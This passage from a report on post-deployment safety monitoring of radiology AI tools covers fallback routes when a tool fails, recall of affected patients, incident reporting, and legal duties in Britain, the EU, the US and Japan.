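In the College's case, the radiographer had already seen the child's abnormality, so there was a route that didn't depend on the software, but it had fallen out of use. Suppose radiographers used to notice 60% of bleeds and phone the radiologist about them. If they continue after the tool arrives, and their misses are independent of the tool's, 96% of adults' bleeds get early attention. If they stop, the figure for adults falls to 90%, which is still much better than before the tool. For children it falls from 60% to zero, but the average across all patients would still show an improvement.

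The College recommends keeping such a second route, either by having radiographers report critical findings directly or by having them check that the tool has prioritised the right scans. A time limit also helps. If every emergency head scan has to be read within an hour, flagged or not, no failure of the tool can leave a scan unread for a whole shift.

Staff also need to be able to work without the tool. AHRQ compares clinicians who supervise AI with pilots in the 1970s and 1980s, who missed warnings, trusted autopilots too much and lost manual skill. Aviation reduced these problems through redesign, clearer accountability, and training that covered both human judgment and the limits of automation. A hospital can apply this by switching the triage tool off for planned shifts, including a night shift, and recording how long urgent scans wait. This may reveal simple gaps, such as a radiographer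 not knowing which number to call.

Rehearsal cannot make up for a shortage of staff. In the Swedish breast-screening trial mentioned earlier, AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If a screening service reduced its radiologists' hours to match, going back to reading without AI would take 79% more hours than the service had left (1 / 0.56 = 1.79). The plan therefore has to specify where the extra readers would come from or which appointments the service would postpone.

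### Finding patients already affected

Suspending a tool protects only future patients, so the hospital also has to find those whose care the fault has already affected, starting with the dates the fault began and ended. For each scan, this requires a record of the output, the software version and the time a clinician opened the output.

The search depends on the kind of harm. In the paediatric case, a radiologist eventually read every scan, so the likely harm is delay rather than a missed diagnosis. At 300 scans a year, 18 months of use would mean checking 450 children's scans. Only the 13 or 14 scans that showed a bleed, and any with other urgent findings, need a closer look at how long the child waited and what happened next.

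Missed diagnoses take more work. Suppose the bleed detector had 60% sensitivity over 1,000 scans that included 100 bleeds. It missed 40 bleeds, and radiologists found 34 of those themselves, leaving six unreported. Re-reading all 906 scans reported as clear would take about 75 hours at five minutes each. If the hospital instead runs them through the repaired tool, it gets about 50 flags, which take about four hours to review and should include five of the six bleeds. It will probably find fewer, because bleeds that both the tool and a radiologist missed tend to be hard to see. The hospital could also re-read the scans of patients who went home or take blood thinners, even if the repaired tool doesn't flag them.

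Hospitals have limited time to correct wrong measurements, because these can change when a patient is next scanned. In the nodule audit described earlier, two versions of a tool differed enough to alter follow-up in about 20% of patients. If a hospital discovers such a fault after 400 scans, about 80 patients may have the wrong date for their next scan. The hospital should first recheck the patients who were told to wait longest or were discharged from follow-up, since nobody else will look at their nodules soon.

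### Telling patients, the maker and the regulator

A patient whose treatment was delayed needs to hear what happened, what it means for them and what the hospital will do next. English healthcare providers have a legal duty of candour when a safety incident causes significant harm, whether or not software was involved. The treating team can explain the delay before the investigation ends, as long as it says which facts are still uncertain. For a large patient recall, a prepared letter and a staffed telephone line save days.

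This conversation is easier if patients already know that the hospital uses AI. AHRQ advises hospitals to consider when to tell patients, and notes that those who review AI-assisted content can catch errors. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026), from England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, asks for easy ways for patients and staff to raise concerns.

The maker needs the software version, the device identifier and the error logs. The College suggests asking suppliers in advance whether they will help provide these details to the regulator. Reports go through the channels described earlier. The paediatric case is worth reporting even though the tool had no defect, because the maker could add a "patient not covered" label in response.

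### Legal duties in four jurisdictions

The law divides these tasks between makers and hospitals differently from place to place.

| | Maker | Hospital | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | Monitor the device throughout its life | Keep an inventory of certain imaging software; in England, have regard to DCB0160 | Reform proposed, government response awaited |
| European Union | Follow device rules now, and AI Act duties later | Human oversight, monitoring and incident reports under the AI Act | AI Act duties for medical devices start on 2 August 2028 |
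| United States | Report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | Report certain serious events | Draft guidance encourages monitoring plans |
| Japan | Obtain approval for significant changes | Report device problems when needed to prevent harm | Rules for self-learning tools unsettled |

In Great Britain, regulations passed in 2024 require makers to run a surveillance system that monitors performance and analyses feedback, in proportion to the device's risk. The regulations took effect in June 2025, although the College's guidance gives the date as October 2024. The College expects hospitals to check that suppliers comply.

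The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an independent body set up by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published recommendations on 10 September, none of which is binding yet. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), they include continuous monitoring of AI devices, a public search tool for safety information, and staged authorisation, under which a new model starts with close supervision and tight limits. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* also lists fines for makers that break the law, a toolkit to help hospitals judge whether they are ready, and contracts that state each party's safeguards.

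The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to follow the maker's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and monitor how the system works. An organisation that has reason to think the system poses a risk must suspend it and inform the maker and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. For medical devices, the Act limits the maker's incident reports to breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries.

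Hospitals have longer to prepare than they expected. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. High-risk AI systems in products such as medical devices now have until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, according to the law firm CMS. High-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product have until 2 December 2027. The duties may also change. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, written before the amendments became law, describes a separate proposal from December 2025 to make device law the main framework for medical AI.

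**United States.** *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper from the Paragon Health Institute, an American policy institute, explains that in draft guidance of January 2025 the FDA asks makers to manage a device's risks throughout its life but only encourages them to submit a monitoring plan, which the agency may require in some cases. The FDA can also order a study of a marketed device, for example if its failure would probably have serious consequences or if children use it widely. Paragon notes that the agency doesn't review tools that a hospital builds for itself or many of those supplied with electronic health records, and that no one is clearly responsible for checking them.

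In Japan, diagnostic AI needs approval or certification as a medical device, so the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety in the Healthcare Sector* (2026) covers only other health products based on language models. The Japan Federation of Medical Devices Associations' *A Study of Reviews of Software as a Medical Device* reports that a maker who trains an approved tool on more data has to apply for a change to the approval. Under a second route, called IDATEN, the maker can agree on a plan of improvements with the regulator in advance and then notify the regulator of each one. Only four companies in the working group had used IDATEN.

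Tools that keep learning inside each hospital don't fit Japan's approval system. The regulator told the group that it might not be able to approve a device as a single product if the device was likely to perform differently from one hospital to another. It is also still undecided how hospitals, doctors and makers should divide responsibility for such tools.

### Who should carry the work

Fang and colleagues argue in their policy brief that monitoring cannot be left to individual hospitals, which differ widely in resources. They want policymakers to consider requiring vendors to enable monitoring as a condition of deployment. Vendors are often reluctant to reveal how their products work, so the brief also suggests oversight by an independent body. In radiology, this could be the American College of Radiology, which already accredits imaging departments and is developing a scheme for AI. Under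 the brief's proposal, that scheme would include real-time monitoring. The researchers acknowledge that hospitals with few labelled scans or little computing power may struggle to use the monitor they developed at Stanford.

Paragon Health Institute wants a narrower system that would limit additional surveillance to devices that can give different outputs for identical inputs and are capable of causing significant harm. Existing safety processes would cover the rest. Devices that adapt to new data would undergo their original tests again, at lengthening intervals if the results stayed stable. Devices with built-in randomness, such as those based on language models, would send anonymised summaries of their performance to a registry shared by hospitals. Participation would be voluntary, but fear of lawsuits would be one incentive for makers to join.

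Paragon mainly argues that expensive monitoring would slow the adoption of useful tools and favour rich hospitals over poor ones, and that the FDA lacks the staff to do the monitoring itself. Its definition of unpredictability is harder to defend. A fixed image classifier gives the same answer every time it reads the same scan, yet the Scottish mammography tool recalled far more women after the machines' software changed. Repeating the original tests would have missed the problem because the old test images lacked the new processing. Paragon does allow hospitals to add their own data, and it counts gaps in the training data as a source of unpredictability. But if such gaps are enough to make a device subject to surveillance, few diagnostic tools would be exempt.

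Reviewing 200 random scans, however, takes nearly 17 hours, as calculated earlier. Doing this every quarter for ten tools would take a hospital about 670 hours of expert time a year, or roughly 40% of a full-time radiologist's hours. In the MHRA's announcement, Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, a British charity, calls the NHS's capacity, skills and systems for monitoring "the real test". The College also treats funding and expertise as essential to its own guidance.

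If 20 hospitals shared the reviews, each would need to review only ten scans per tool per quarter. The pooled results would measure the product's overall performance but provide little information about any one site. If a local fault doubled one hospital's error rate from 5.5% to 11%, its sample of ten scans would still contain no errors nearly a third of the time.

The work is therefore best divided according to who can see the fault. A vendor can compare results from all its customers, test each update and supply the logs, and requiring this would spare every hospital from building the same system. But vendor monitoring would not have revealed that one emergency department put children on the adults' reading list. The hospital has to check how its own staff use the tool, and it needs paid staff time to do so. The Commission's proposal for contracts addresses part of this problem. HTN reports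 that it aims to ensure frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". A contract can require the vendor to provide data and support, but the hospital still has to employ someone to read the data and act on them.
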